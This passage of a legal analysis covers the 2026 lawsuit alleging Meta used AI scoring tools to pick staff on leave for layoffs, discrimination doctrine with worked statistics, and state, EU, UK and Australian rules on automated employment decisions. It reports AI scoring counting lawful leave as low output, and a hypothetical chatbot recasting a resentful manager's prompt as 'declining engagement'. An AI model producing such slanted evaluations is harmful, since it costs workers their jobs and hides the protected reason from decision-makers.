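In April 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce, and in May it notified those affected. On 13 July, 26 of them sued anonymously in federal court in California. All 26 had taken legally protected leave, or had requested or received a disability adjustment, according to ABC7 Chicago's *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (2026), an Associated Press story. Eight are women who took maternity or pregnancy-related leave, and four are men who took parental leave.

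The plaintiffs suing Meta allege that it scored and ranked its staff with several internal AI systems. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, lists Metamate, the company's chatbot; "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents; AI-assisted review tools; dashboards of how much AI each person used; and productivity scores based on keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content and browsing. The plaintiffs say Meta left these systems running while people were on leave, which lowered their scores, and then used the scores to decide whom to lay off. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes their claim that the layoff list did not come from "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work".

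Meta denies this. Linh Doan, one of its personnel directors, declared that business leaders chose people by job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. She said that AI did not make any of the selections and that Meta did not choose any of the 26 because of leave, disability or any other protected characteristic.

Both accounts could be partly true. Doan's list includes past ratings, and if leave had lowered someone's rating, a manager who had never seen a dashboard could still have chosen her because of the lower rating. Meta's denial that it considered AI usage in performance reviews is more important, because the plaintiffs say it did. The company's earlier plan to grade employees on their use of AI makes the plaintiffs' version plausible, but doesn't show that anyone lost a job because of such a grade.

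The plaintiffs had all agreed to take workplace disputes to arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge or jury. They had already started arbitration and asked the court only to keep them employed in the meantime. On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused an emergency order, writing that the plaintiffs lacked evidence of how Meta had chosen people because "they were not in the rooms where it happened". Reuters reporter Wiessner writes in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* that Orrick felt bound to accept Meta's account because the plaintiffs had nothing to rebut it.

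An emergency order also requires harm that can't be repaired later. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* explains that Orrick thought an arbitrator could compensate the plaintiffs for lost health insurance, leave and unvested shares. He was more worried about four people on Meta-sponsored visas, who would have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. He ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected them.

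Orrick did write that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions going to the merits", a phrase their lawyers emphasized. This is a lower standard than showing that they would probably win. Federal courts in the western United States can grant a temporary order to someone who meets only the lower standard, if she would suffer far more than the other side from waiting. Orrick thought the claims deserved testing. According to Black (2026), in *'Wave of the Future'*, he added that disclosure of evidence during arbitration would be necessary "to test the credibility of Meta's declarants".

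The plaintiffs also wanted a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that would protect their jobs until the arbitrations ended. Meta replied that this would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent for business operations", according to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026). At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to get the injunction. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that the evidence had not persuaded Orrick that they would probably win. He thought arbitration was likely a better place for the claims, and the plaintiffs can ask there for an independent audit of the layoffs. At that point, no court had decided whether software influenced any of the layoff selections.

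### Intention and effect

American law offers two main ways to prove discrimination. One is to show disparate treatment, meaning that an employer treated someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex, race or disability. Whitlock, the Ohio adjuster who thinks her company dismissed her for her age, would bring this kind of claim. One of the Meta plaintiffs similarly alleges that a manager warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected for the layoffs. If he can prove that, he doesn't need to show that Meta used AI.

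Disparate impact covers a neutral-looking practice that burdens a protected group more than others and isn't necessary for the job, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971, in a case about a power company that required diplomas and test scores for its better jobs. Those requirements shut out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they were related to job performance.

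A disparate impact claim has up to three stages. First, the employee must identify a particular practice and show that it disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer shows this, the employee can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less harm.

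A manager who applies a biased measure by hand can cause the same disparity as a program that applies it automatically, so pointing out that people made the decisions does not fully answer a disparate impact claim.

This kind of claim suits scoring systems, which treat thousands of people the same way and produce numbers that an expert can compare. It is much less suited to a chatbot's drafts, because a manager who uses one slanted letter from ChatGPT harms one person and creates no statistics. Lawyers could try to show that an employer's drafting tool wrote worse letters about women across thousands of cases, but they would need to obtain the letters, and the average differences in recent tests of generated text have been small.

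Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal discrimination law, doesn't protect people on leave as a group. The Meta plaintiffs' lawyers argue that women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave, so a system that records absence as poor performance disadvantages women more than men. The Family and Medical Leave Act applies more directly because it forbids an employer to use protected leave as a negative factor, as Holland & Hart's *When Neutral AI Metrics Aren't* points out. An employer may still lay off someone who is on leave, but only if it would have done so without the leave.

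### How leave lowers a score

Suppose two adjusters each close ten claims a week. One works all 52 weeks and closes 520. The other takes twelve weeks' leave and closes 400. A dashboard that divides both totals by 52 will put the second adjuster at 7.7 claims a week, 23 per cent below her colleague, although they work at the same speed. Dividing her total by the 40 weeks she worked corrects the error.

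Other measures are harder to fix. If the system counts only the past 90 days and she was away for 80 of them, one difficult claim could put her at the bottom of the ranking. Her colleagues will also have taken over her open claims, so she may close few in her first month back even if the software excludes her absence. One Meta plaintiff alleges that her AI-adoption score fell after her leave because the system treated her time away as a gap instead of removing it from the measurement period, according to Holland & Hart. Excluding absences also doesn't help an employee whose disability slows her down all year.

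If a language model then summarizes the 7.7 as "productivity fell noticeably this year", someone reading that in a layoff meeting would have no reason to ask about leave.

### A biased supervisor and an unbiased decision-maker

American lawyers call an unprejudiced decision-maker a "cat's paw" when a biased supervisor uses them to punish someone. The term comes from a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire, then eats them while the cat nurses its burnt paw.

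The Supreme Court decided the leading case, *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*, in 2011. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist, and two of his supervisors resented his absences for military duty. One gave him a warning for breaking a rule that Staub said didn't exist. The other later reported him for violating the terms of the warning. The head of personnel, whom nobody accused of hostility to the army, relied on that report, looked through his file and dismissed him.

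In Staub v. Proctor Hospital, the Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of bias, intends the act to get an employee punished, and the act is a sufficiently direct cause of the punishment. An independent investigation doesn't automatically protect the employer, but it can if the dismissal rests on reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased act. Staub sued under a law that protects service members, but courts have since applied the same reasoning to other kinds of discrimination. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, applied it to a medical leave claim in 2017.

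Suppose Dana Whitlock takes twelve weeks off for surgery, and her manager resents covering her work. He gives a chatbot a few dates and asks it to "summarise my concerns about Dana's reliability". It produces a paragraph about "inconsistent availability and declining engagement". The personnel director, who has never met Whitlock, reads the paragraph and dismisses her.

If the manager had written "she's always off sick", the director might have asked whether the absences were protected leave. The chatbot removed the phrase that would have warned the director but kept the accusation. Legally, though, the manager still acted out of resentment, and his prompt could be good evidence of it.

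Any argument by the company that the model assessed Whitlock independently should fail if the model had only the manager's account to work from. Asking another model to compare the letter with the manager's notes wouldn't help, since it would show only that the two matched. The company would have a better defence if the director had opened the claims records herself and found, say, that Whitlock had been approving payments to a relative.

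Cat's paw liability depends on a person with a motive, so it doesn't fit a case where the manager is fair and the slant comes from the model. Ordinary disparate treatment doesn't fit well either, and a single letter can't supply the statistics for a disparate impact claim. Whitlock's strongest evidence might be proof that the company knew about the slant and kept using the tool.

The UK Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in a whistleblowing case, *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019). A manager had built up a false record of poor performance against an employee who reported wrongdoing, and a colleague believed it and dismissed her. The court decided that the whistleblowing was the real reason for the dismissal. If Innes wanted to be rid of Calder for reporting wrongdoing, he couldn't necessarily conceal that reason by having an unsuspecting chair rely on a chatbot's summary.

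### A threefold gap that passes the four-fifths rule

Suppose a company with 1,100 employees lays off 105 of them, after ranking everyone with software that counts leave as low output.

| Group | Staff | Laid off | Share laid off | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took no leave | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 92% |
| Took leave | 100 | 25 | 25% | 75% |

People who took leave were about three times as likely to lose their jobs (25 ÷ 8 ≈ 3.1). But the company's lawyer might instead compare the shares who kept their jobs, which gives a ratio of about 0.82 (75 ÷ 92). That passes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines. Agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate as evidence of a disparate impact.

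The rule is more useful for hiring, where employers usually reject most applicants. In a layoff most people keep their jobs, so the two retention rates are bound to be fairly close. This company could have laid off 26 of the 100 and still passed. The guidelines concern race, sex and ethnic group, so applying the rule to people who took leave extends it beyond its intended use. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can also count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant.

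A court would therefore want to know whether chance could explain the gap. If leave had made no difference, about 9.5 of the 100 would have lost their jobs, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. The figure of 25 is 5.5 standard deviations higher, and courts often start to take a disparity seriously at two or three.

Ruling out chance doesn't prove that the software caused the gap. Suppose the company had closed a 40-person recruiting team, half of whom had taken leave. Outside that team, it laid off 5 of the 80 people who had taken leave (6.3 per cent) and 60 of the 980 who hadn't (6.1 per cent), so the gap almost disappears. The court would then ask why the company had closed that team. An expert would need the company's records to make similar comparisons for job, location and seniority.

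The gap also shrinks if the employees have to prove sex discrimination. Suppose 80 of the 100 people who took leave were women, the other 1,000 staff were half women and half men, and men and women within each row of the table lost their jobs at the same rate. The company would then have laid off 60 of its 580 women (10.3 per cent) and 45 of its 520 men (8.7 per cent). Chance could easily produce that difference. A lawyer would do better to start with the leave law, or to compare women who took pregnancy leave with everyone else.

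If the employees established a disparate impact, the company would have to explain why it needed this particular measure. It might well persuade a court that output matters, but it would find it much harder to justify counting weeks when people were lawfully absent, because excluding those weeks would be easy and would make the measure more accurate.

No one can yet do any of these calculations for Meta from public information. The lawsuit has 26 plaintiffs out of about 8,000 people laid off, but an expert can't use those figures to estimate the layoff rate because the lawsuit includes only people who had taken leave or asked for an adjustment. The expert would need to know how many employees took leave, how many did not, and how many Meta laid off from each group.

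### Why so few cases reach a court

In July Wiessner said the Meta lawsuit appeared to be the first against a major American company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs. Lawyers had widely predicted a wave of such cases, but it hasn't arrived, partly because employees rarely know what software their employer used. The Meta plaintiffs' lawyers said the company "holds virtually all the relevant information", and publicly asked current and former employees to come forward.

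When a company asks people aged 40 or over to give up their age claims in return for severance pay in a group layoff, federal law requires it to list the job titles and ages of the people it selected and the ages of those it kept. Whitlock could check the list for a pattern by age, but it wouldn't show who had taken leave or whether anyone had consulted a model. If she signed the agreement, she would normally lose her right to sue.

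Arbitration is the other big obstacle. Most American workers have agreed to it, Wiessner reports, which generally means they can't bring a class action or put their case to a jury. An arbitrator can order an employer to hand over documents, so proof is still possible. But the process is usually confidential. Christine Webber, a lawyer who represents employees, told Reuters that a worker who proved a system discriminated would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees". The next worker would have to pay for the same expert and find the same evidence again.

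The Meta plaintiffs could go before a judge only because their arbitration agreements, like many others, allow requests to a court for temporary orders. Companies normally use that exception to protect trade secrets or stop people from poaching clients. Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer, told Black that he expects arbitrators to decide the Meta claims in private, with little effect on later cases even if the workers win.

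Some of that secrecy may not last. A California judge found the secrecy of Meta's employee arbitrations unconscionable, or too unfair to enforce, and decided that the results can be public, according to AZA, the law firm representing former Meta engineer Ferras Hamad. One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, but the 26 plaintiffs could cite it.

The best-known American lawsuits over workplace AI are about hiring, where arbitration is less of a barrier. Job applicants are suing Workday, alleging that its screening software discriminates by age, race and disability. They never signed an arbitration agreement with Workday, which denies their claims. In January 2026 other applicants sued Eightfold AI, alleging that it collected their data without consent to build profiles for employers.

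The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can demand an employer's records, so it could have uncovered some of what employees can't see. But President Donald Trump's administration has told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. It argues that the doctrine undermines meritocracy and encourages people to blame discrimination for any imbalance in a workforce. The closed recruiting team shows that an imbalance can have another cause, but that is a reason to examine the records, and the EEOC is now less likely to do so. The commission has dropped some workers' cases, ABC7 Chicago reports. Those workers can still sue on their own, and several states also ban disparate impact.

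The federal retreat can explain at most part of the shortage of cases, because it doesn't apply to disparate treatment claims and the Family and Medical Leave Act has its own rules.

### Hidden harm or little harm

Lawsuits may also be rare because employers' software seldom discriminates in ways that lead to people losing their jobs. Many employers say they use models only for drafting, and recent models show little bias, on average, based on people's names. Employment lawyers often work for a share of what they win, so they have a strong reason to look for good cases, and they did find the ones against Workday and Eightfold. Supporters of AI could also argue that a consistent measure, even a flawed one, may discriminate less than the managers it replaces.

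The harm may be rare, but the lack of lawsuits is weak evidence of that. Secrecy and arbitration would keep the number of lawsuits low even if the harm were common. Claims about dismissals also take time to appear, and many employers have had these tools for only a year or two.

Layoff data would provide better evidence. Researchers could measure the gap in layoff rates between people who took leave and similar people who didn't, before and after some employers adopted scoring software, and compare the change with that at employers that hadn't adopted it. If the gap grew only at employers using the software, that would suggest hidden harm, while no change at either group would support the more reassuring explanation, at least for leave. For generated text, researchers would need to collect drafts and compare what happened to similar employees whose managers did and didn't use a model.

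Telling employees about the software would provide another test. If employees filed more claims after learning that a model had played a part, and arbitrators who saw the records upheld a fair number of them, employees had probably been missing good claims because they didn't know about the software. If claims rose but most of them failed even with the records, that would suggest that people were suspicious of software that hadn't harmed them. California requires arbitration companies to publish basic data on employment cases, including who won, but the data don't show whether AI was involved.

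The audit that the Meta plaintiffs want could answer the question for one company. An auditor could recalculate each score without the weeks of leave, adjust the performance ratings to match, and count how many of the people laid off would have ranked above someone Meta kept. The auditor would also have to find out who saw the scores and ratings before choosing whom to lay off, because a miscalculated number could have led to a layoff only if someone used it.

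## Laws on automated employment decisions

Discrimination law mostly leaves employees to find out for themselves that software contributed to a decision. Newer laws give employers duties such as telling staff about the software, keeping records and having a person check the result. Legislators wrote most of these laws with scoring systems in mind. A few words in a definition usually determine whether a law also covers a manager like Innes, who chooses the rating himself and has a model write the text. As of December 2026, Illinois law probably covers him, but Colorado's new act probably won't. From late 2027, coverage in the European Union may depend on whether he wrote the review before he opened the chatbot.

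### Europe's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act of 2024 allows software that evaluates workers but classes it as "high-risk". The category includes systems intended to monitor or evaluate performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion, dismissal or the terms of work. Employers that use such a system will have to put competent people in charge of it, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it. Vendors will have heavier duties, including risk management and technical documentation. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports.

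A vendor can avoid these duties if its product does only certain limited tasks. One exemption covers software that improves work a person has already completed. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give an example very close to Innes's case. Managers at a consultancy decide on promotions, write their justifications and assign ratings. A writing assistant then tidies the language, applies the house style and flags wording that may be biased, and the managers check the result. The Commission considers the assistant exempt because it doesn't change outcomes or create new content.

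Innes's one-line request for a review wouldn't qualify, because he has no finished review to improve and nearly everything in the draft would be new. The guidelines also treat AI-generated appraisals that go directly into employee files as evaluations of performance. On that reading, a tool like Citi's would be high-risk in the EU even if the manager rewrote half the draft. BCG's PRIME is harder to classify because it starts from a project leader's notes, which may or may not count as a completed assessment.

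Another exemption covers preparatory tasks, such as indexing and searching files. The Commission's example is a system that collects attendance records and sends them to managers as a report, without scoring or flagging anyone. Software that recommends an outcome or evaluates the particular case goes beyond preparation. SpeakUp's tool might therefore be exempt when it files interview notes, but probably not when it drafts findings about an employee's conduct. The guidelines also call for connected components to be assessed together, so a vendor couldn't avoid the rules by selling the two functions as separate modules.

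None of the exemptions applies if the system profiles people, which means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their performance at work. Even the cautious tool Dellarocas proposes could count as profiling. Searching Calder's records for a document is preparatory, but picking out the occasions when she did something impressive looks a lot like evaluating her.

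Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification either. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) states that there is "NO human-in-the-loop exemption". Human oversight is one of the duties the Act attaches to high-risk systems. JPMorgan's policy of calling the output a "starting point" might help it meet that duty, but its tool would still be in the high-risk category.

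General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify, because classification depends on the vendor's intended use, and nobody sells the ordinary version of ChatGPT as a way to evaluate staff. However, a company that changes a product's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the vendor's duties. This could apply to an employer that told all its managers to write reviews with a general chatbot. The law is much less clear when one manager does so alone, against company policy.

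The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and courts could read the Act differently. Vendors also decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption. Those that claim one must still register the product in an EU database, according to Freshfields, so a union could at least look up which vendors have claimed exemptions for their review tools.

### Nervous voices and defensive emails

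The AI Act's ban on AI that infers people's emotions at work has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical or safety reasons. An investigator in Dublin couldn't use video software that labels a witness "anxious", or a transcription service that rates the stress in a witness's voice.

The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing rhythm. If Pryce gave a model the written transcript of Tully's interview and the model labelled him "evasive and hostile", the ban wouldn't apply, although the label could do him just as much harm. California has now passed its own ban, AB 1883. According to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), it stops employers from using AI surveillance to recognise, infer or predict workers' emotional states.

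### When a decision is "solely" automated

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has covered automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as dismissal clearly does. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises, but people usually still have the right to have a person reconsider their case.

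A manager who only uses a model for drafting is outside Article 22 of the GDPR, because the manager makes the decision. But a person's signature isn't always enough to avoid it. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court thought it hadn't shown that their role was much more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. By the same logic, a model's advice to dismiss somebody could be the decision if the manager merely adopts it. No such ruling has yet concerned a chatbot, and a chatbot's advice may come with qualifications, unlike the score in the SCHUFA case. The EU is also considering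 changes to the GDPR, but the law firm Freshfields expects no agreement on them until the first half of 2027.

Britain loosened its version of the rule on 5 February 2026, and employers there can now generally make significant decisions by software alone under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. They must tell the employee about the decision, let her comment on and contest it, and have a person intervene if she asks. These safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't fully define that phrase, but it requires the employer to consider how far profiling produced the decision.

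The older, stricter approach still applies to sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or trade union membership. Personnel files contain a lot of this data. Calder's sick notes are health data, and a transcript in which her union representative speaks reveals that she belongs to a union. An insurer that let software dismiss her based on such a file would normally need her explicit consent or specific legal authority. But if the chair reads the evidence and uses a model only to write the letter, none of these rules on automated decisions applies.

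Australia has passed a weaker rule. From 10 December 2026, organisations under its Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make. They must also describe the kinds for which a program does something "substantially and directly related" to making the decision, which could include recommending a dismissal. However, the Act largely exempts private employers' handling of employee records, so the rule will not cover most reviews and dismissals at private companies.

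### A stronger rule for platform workers

Couriers, drivers and others who find work through an app have better protection in the EU. The Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

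The directive covers systems that "take or support" decisions, so a platform can't avoid it by having an employee click "approve". The directive doesn't forbid an employee from making a decision and then having a model write the reasons, but the platform remains responsible for giving the real ones. None of these rules would protect Calder, who is an ordinary employee, even if her insurer moved her to Dublin. Unions want the European Parliament's proposed directive partly because it would extend similar rights to people like her.

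### California's three sets of rules

California employers will soon face three separate definitions of an automated system. The broadest is in the state's civil rights regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, which cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. Employers may not use such a system to discriminate, and they must keep its data for four years. Word processors and spellcheckers are exempt as long as they don't make the decision. A model that drafts a manager's review of an employee could count if the text helps someone set the employee's bonus. The regulations don't require the employer to tell the employee that it used the model.

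The state's privacy rules on automated decisions, which start on 1 January 2027, are much narrower. They apply to larger businesses and others that handle a lot of personal data, and only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. ZwillGen explains that the definition excludes systems whose outputs get meaningful human review. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the power to change the decision. A manager who uses a model only for drafting should easily meet that standard, but one who reads only the model's summary and recommendation might not.

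The third set is the "No Robo Bosses" law, SB 947. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in October 2025, objecting that it would impose notice requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", as HR Dive reported. SB 947 passed the Assembly 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as work product or witness interviews. The employer must also give the employee a separate, plain-language written notice when it tells her of the decision. She can then ask for a description of her data that the system used.

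The law applies to systems that issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". A model's answer of "yes, dismiss her" is a recommendation, but a two-page draft letter is harder to call simplified. A summary of forty pages of interviews is simpler than the interviews, but an employer would argue that the legislature had scores and rankings in mind. Even if the summary did count, the duties would apply only if the employer relied on it "primarily", a word the law doesn't define. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* raised the same objection to the vetoed bill, which gave no clear guidance on where relying "primarily" on a system became relying on it "solely".

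*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Senator McNerney's office, described the bill as requiring human verification when employers use these systems "to assist" in disciplinary decisions. The enacted duty is narrower, because an employer that only used a model for some assistance doesn't have to corroborate anything or notify anyone. An earlier draft required notice whenever a system assisted, but legislators removed that requirement.

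The list of acceptable corroboration includes supervisors' evaluations, which a model may also have written. If a chatbot drafted three years of vague or slanted reviews, an employer could use them to corroborate another model's recommendation, even though both might rest on the same manager's opinion.

SB 947 puts the burden of proof on the employer once somebody shows that it used a system to make a disciplinary decision. The employer must then prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. But employees can't sue under the law themselves, so they depend on the state's labor commissioner or a public prosecutor to enforce it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, a small sum for most large employers. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes that reinstatement is also possible, and that would matter much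 more to a dismissed worker.

### Illinois and Colorado

Illinois has the American law most likely to cover drafting with AI. Since 1 January 2026, its Human Rights Act has required employers to tell employees when they use AI with respect to matters including promotion, discipline, discharge and the terms of employment. The definition of AI expressly includes generative systems that produce text in answer to a prompt, and it doesn't require the output to be a score or recommendation. Read literally, the Act requires a company to notify its staff if a manager in Chicago asks ChatGPT to write a disciplinary letter. The state's Department of Human Rights can decide which circumstances require notice, and it could use that power to exempt trivial uses. The Act also forbids AI use that has a discriminatory effect, and employees can eventually take their complaints to court.

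Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the first comprehensive one in any American state, never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, which starts on 1 January 2027. The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), takes the opposite approach to AI drafting. It excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. It also excludes the "communication of decisions", so it should exempt the use of a model to write a dismissal letter after the manager has decided.

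The law applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision about employment, pay or another listed subject. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example through a score or recommendation. The employer must announce beforehand that it uses the system. If the result is bad for the employee, the employer has thirty days to explain in plain language what was decided and how the system contributed. The employee can correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output.

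Someone in Calder's position could therefore correct a record that showed four unsigned payments when there were three, but not the description "not a team player", because the law exempts opinions and scores. They also couldn't sue under the law, since only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties.

The exclusion for drafting may be narrower than it looks. A separate clause exempts summaries only if the system produces no "inference that materially influences" the outcome. A drafting tool can easily add an inference without being asked, such as "Her engagement has declined since the spring." An investigator might argue that the draft changed the manager's mind, even though the employer would say the manager used the tool solely to draft.

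The state's rules could settle some of this. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* set a hearing for 26 October on rules that must be in place before 1 January. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to a presumption of material influence in the October draft. That presumption could matter a lot for drafting tools, because an employer would have to show that the generated text made no real difference to the decision. Crenshaw also complained that businesses would see the final rules only shortly before they took effect. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", so a manager who uses a chatbot is unlikely to be an early target.

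### Attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants fewer state AI laws and has put pressure on legislatures through a December 2025 executive order and a Justice Department task force set up to challenge state laws. In March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress override some state AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and GLACIS (2026), a company that sells compliance services, noted in June that neither Congress nor a court had overridden the states. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued over Colorado's law, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the case could delay it. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date for both Colorado's law and California's privacy rules.

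Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) suggests that opposition from industry and the administration may be influencing some states, and gives Colorado's retreat as the example. California passed SB 947 despite this opposition. The federal No Robot Bosses Act, which would go further than California's law, has not passed.

### Is existing law enough?

Employers' groups argue that these laws mostly duplicate older ones. Governor Newsom partly agreed when he vetoed California's No Robo Bosses Act in 2025. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* lists duplication of existing regulation among his reasons, and Ogletree Deakins notes that California had already finalised two sets of AI rules that year. Laws on discrimination and unfair dismissal apply whether or not a manager used a chatbot. A practical objection to regulating drafting is that employees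 would learn to ignore notices of AI use. If a third of managers use AI to write reviews and feedback, and every use requires a notice, a large share of personnel documents would soon carry one.

The older laws help only an employee who suspects something. The chatbot's paragraph about Whitlock's "declining engagement" contained no score or recommendation. In Colorado, the company could argue that her manager had used the tool only to draft. In California, it could argue that the paragraph wasn't "simplified output" and that the personnel director had relied on the manager's account, not on a system. Both arguments are reasonable, though neither is certain to succeed. Whitlock would probably never get the chance to answer them, because nobody would have told her about the chatbot.

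Drafting therefore falls outside some of these laws, and this gap matters most when the text is written before the decision. A letter that accurately explains a decision already made needs little extra regulation, but a draft review or a summary of evidence can change what the decision-maker thinks, and the experiments on human review suggest that it often will. The Commission's draft guidelines come closest to making this distinction, because they exempt polishing and include generated appraisals. The distinction would be hard to enforce, because only Innes knows whether he had decided on a rating of two before he typed the prompt, unless the company kept a log that shows when he chose the rating and when he typed the prompt.

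### The laws applied to two cases

| Law | Task it covers | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk category | Evaluating workers; informing promotion or dismissal | Competent oversight, logs, notice to workers | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, emotion ban | Inferring emotions at work from biometric data | Don't do it, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
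| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions made solely by software | Avoid them unless an exception applies | 25 May 2018 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Taking or supporting decisions about platform workers | Human decision on termination, written reasons, review | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, chance to contest, human intervention | 5 February 2026 |
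| California civil rights regulations | Making or facilitating employment decisions | No discrimination; keep data for four years | 1 October 2025 |
| California privacy rules | Replacing human judgement in significant decisions | Notice, access, and an opt-out or human appeal | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Scores or recommendations used in discipline or dismissal | Human corroboration and notice, if primarily relied on | 1 July 2027 |
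| Illinois Human Rights Act | AI used with respect to promotion, discipline or discharge | Notice; no discriminatory effect | 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Output that materially influences an employment decision | Notice, explanation, correction, human review | 1 January 2027 |
| Australian Privacy Act | Programs that make or directly shape significant decisions | Description in privacy policy; employee records mostly exempt | 10 December 2026 |

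Innes decides to give an employee a rating of two, types a few notes and has a model write the review. In the EU, the tool would probably count as high-risk from December 2027, unless he had written the review himself and used the tool only to improve the language. Illinois would probably require a notice, since the review affects pay and promotion. California's civil rights regulations might apply if the text helped someone set the employee's bonus, but SB 947 wouldn't, because a review isn't a disciplinary or termination decision. Colorado would exempt the tool as long as it only drafted the text. The British and European rules on automated decisions wouldn't apply, because Innes chose the rating.

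The chair of Calder's hearing might upload the investigation report to an AI tool, ask whether to dismiss her, skim its recommendation to do so and agree. Nearly every law in the table that covers ordinary employees could then apply. In California, the employer would need someone to corroborate the recommendation, perhaps by checking the payment records, and would have to tell her that it had relied primarily on an automated system. In Colorado, it would have to give her an explanation within thirty days. In the EU, a tool meant for such recommendations would be high-risk, and a court might decide that the chair had approved an automated decision without properly reviewing it.

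Calder works in Leeds, so only the British rule protects her, and its protection depends on what counts as meaningful involvement. A chair who skimmed one answer has a weak claim to meaningful involvement, but one who also read the interviews was probably involved enough, even if the chatbot then persuaded them. In that case, the insurer would have no duty under the 2025 Act to tell Calder that it had used a chatbot, and she would have to rely on unfair dismissal law.

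## Confidentiality, legal privilege and disclosure of prompts

An unfair dismissal claim could at least let Calder see what the chair of her hearing typed. Both sides in a tribunal case have a duty to disclose relevant documents, which can include a chatbot's history. Managers may not expect this. According to Morrison Foerster's *Algorithms as Exhibit A* (2026), most people treat AI as a private sounding board and are often more candid in a prompt than in an email.

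### Who else can see the witness notes

Suppose Joan Pryce is investigating Fisk's harassment complaint against Tully and pastes her notes from six interviews into a free chatbot through her personal account. In those interviews, one witness mentioned a colleague's medication, and another asked her to keep a remark confidential. The chatbot's provider now has a copy of the notes, even though they don't appear on any web page. The provider's terms govern how long it keeps the notes, who can read them and whether it can train models on them.

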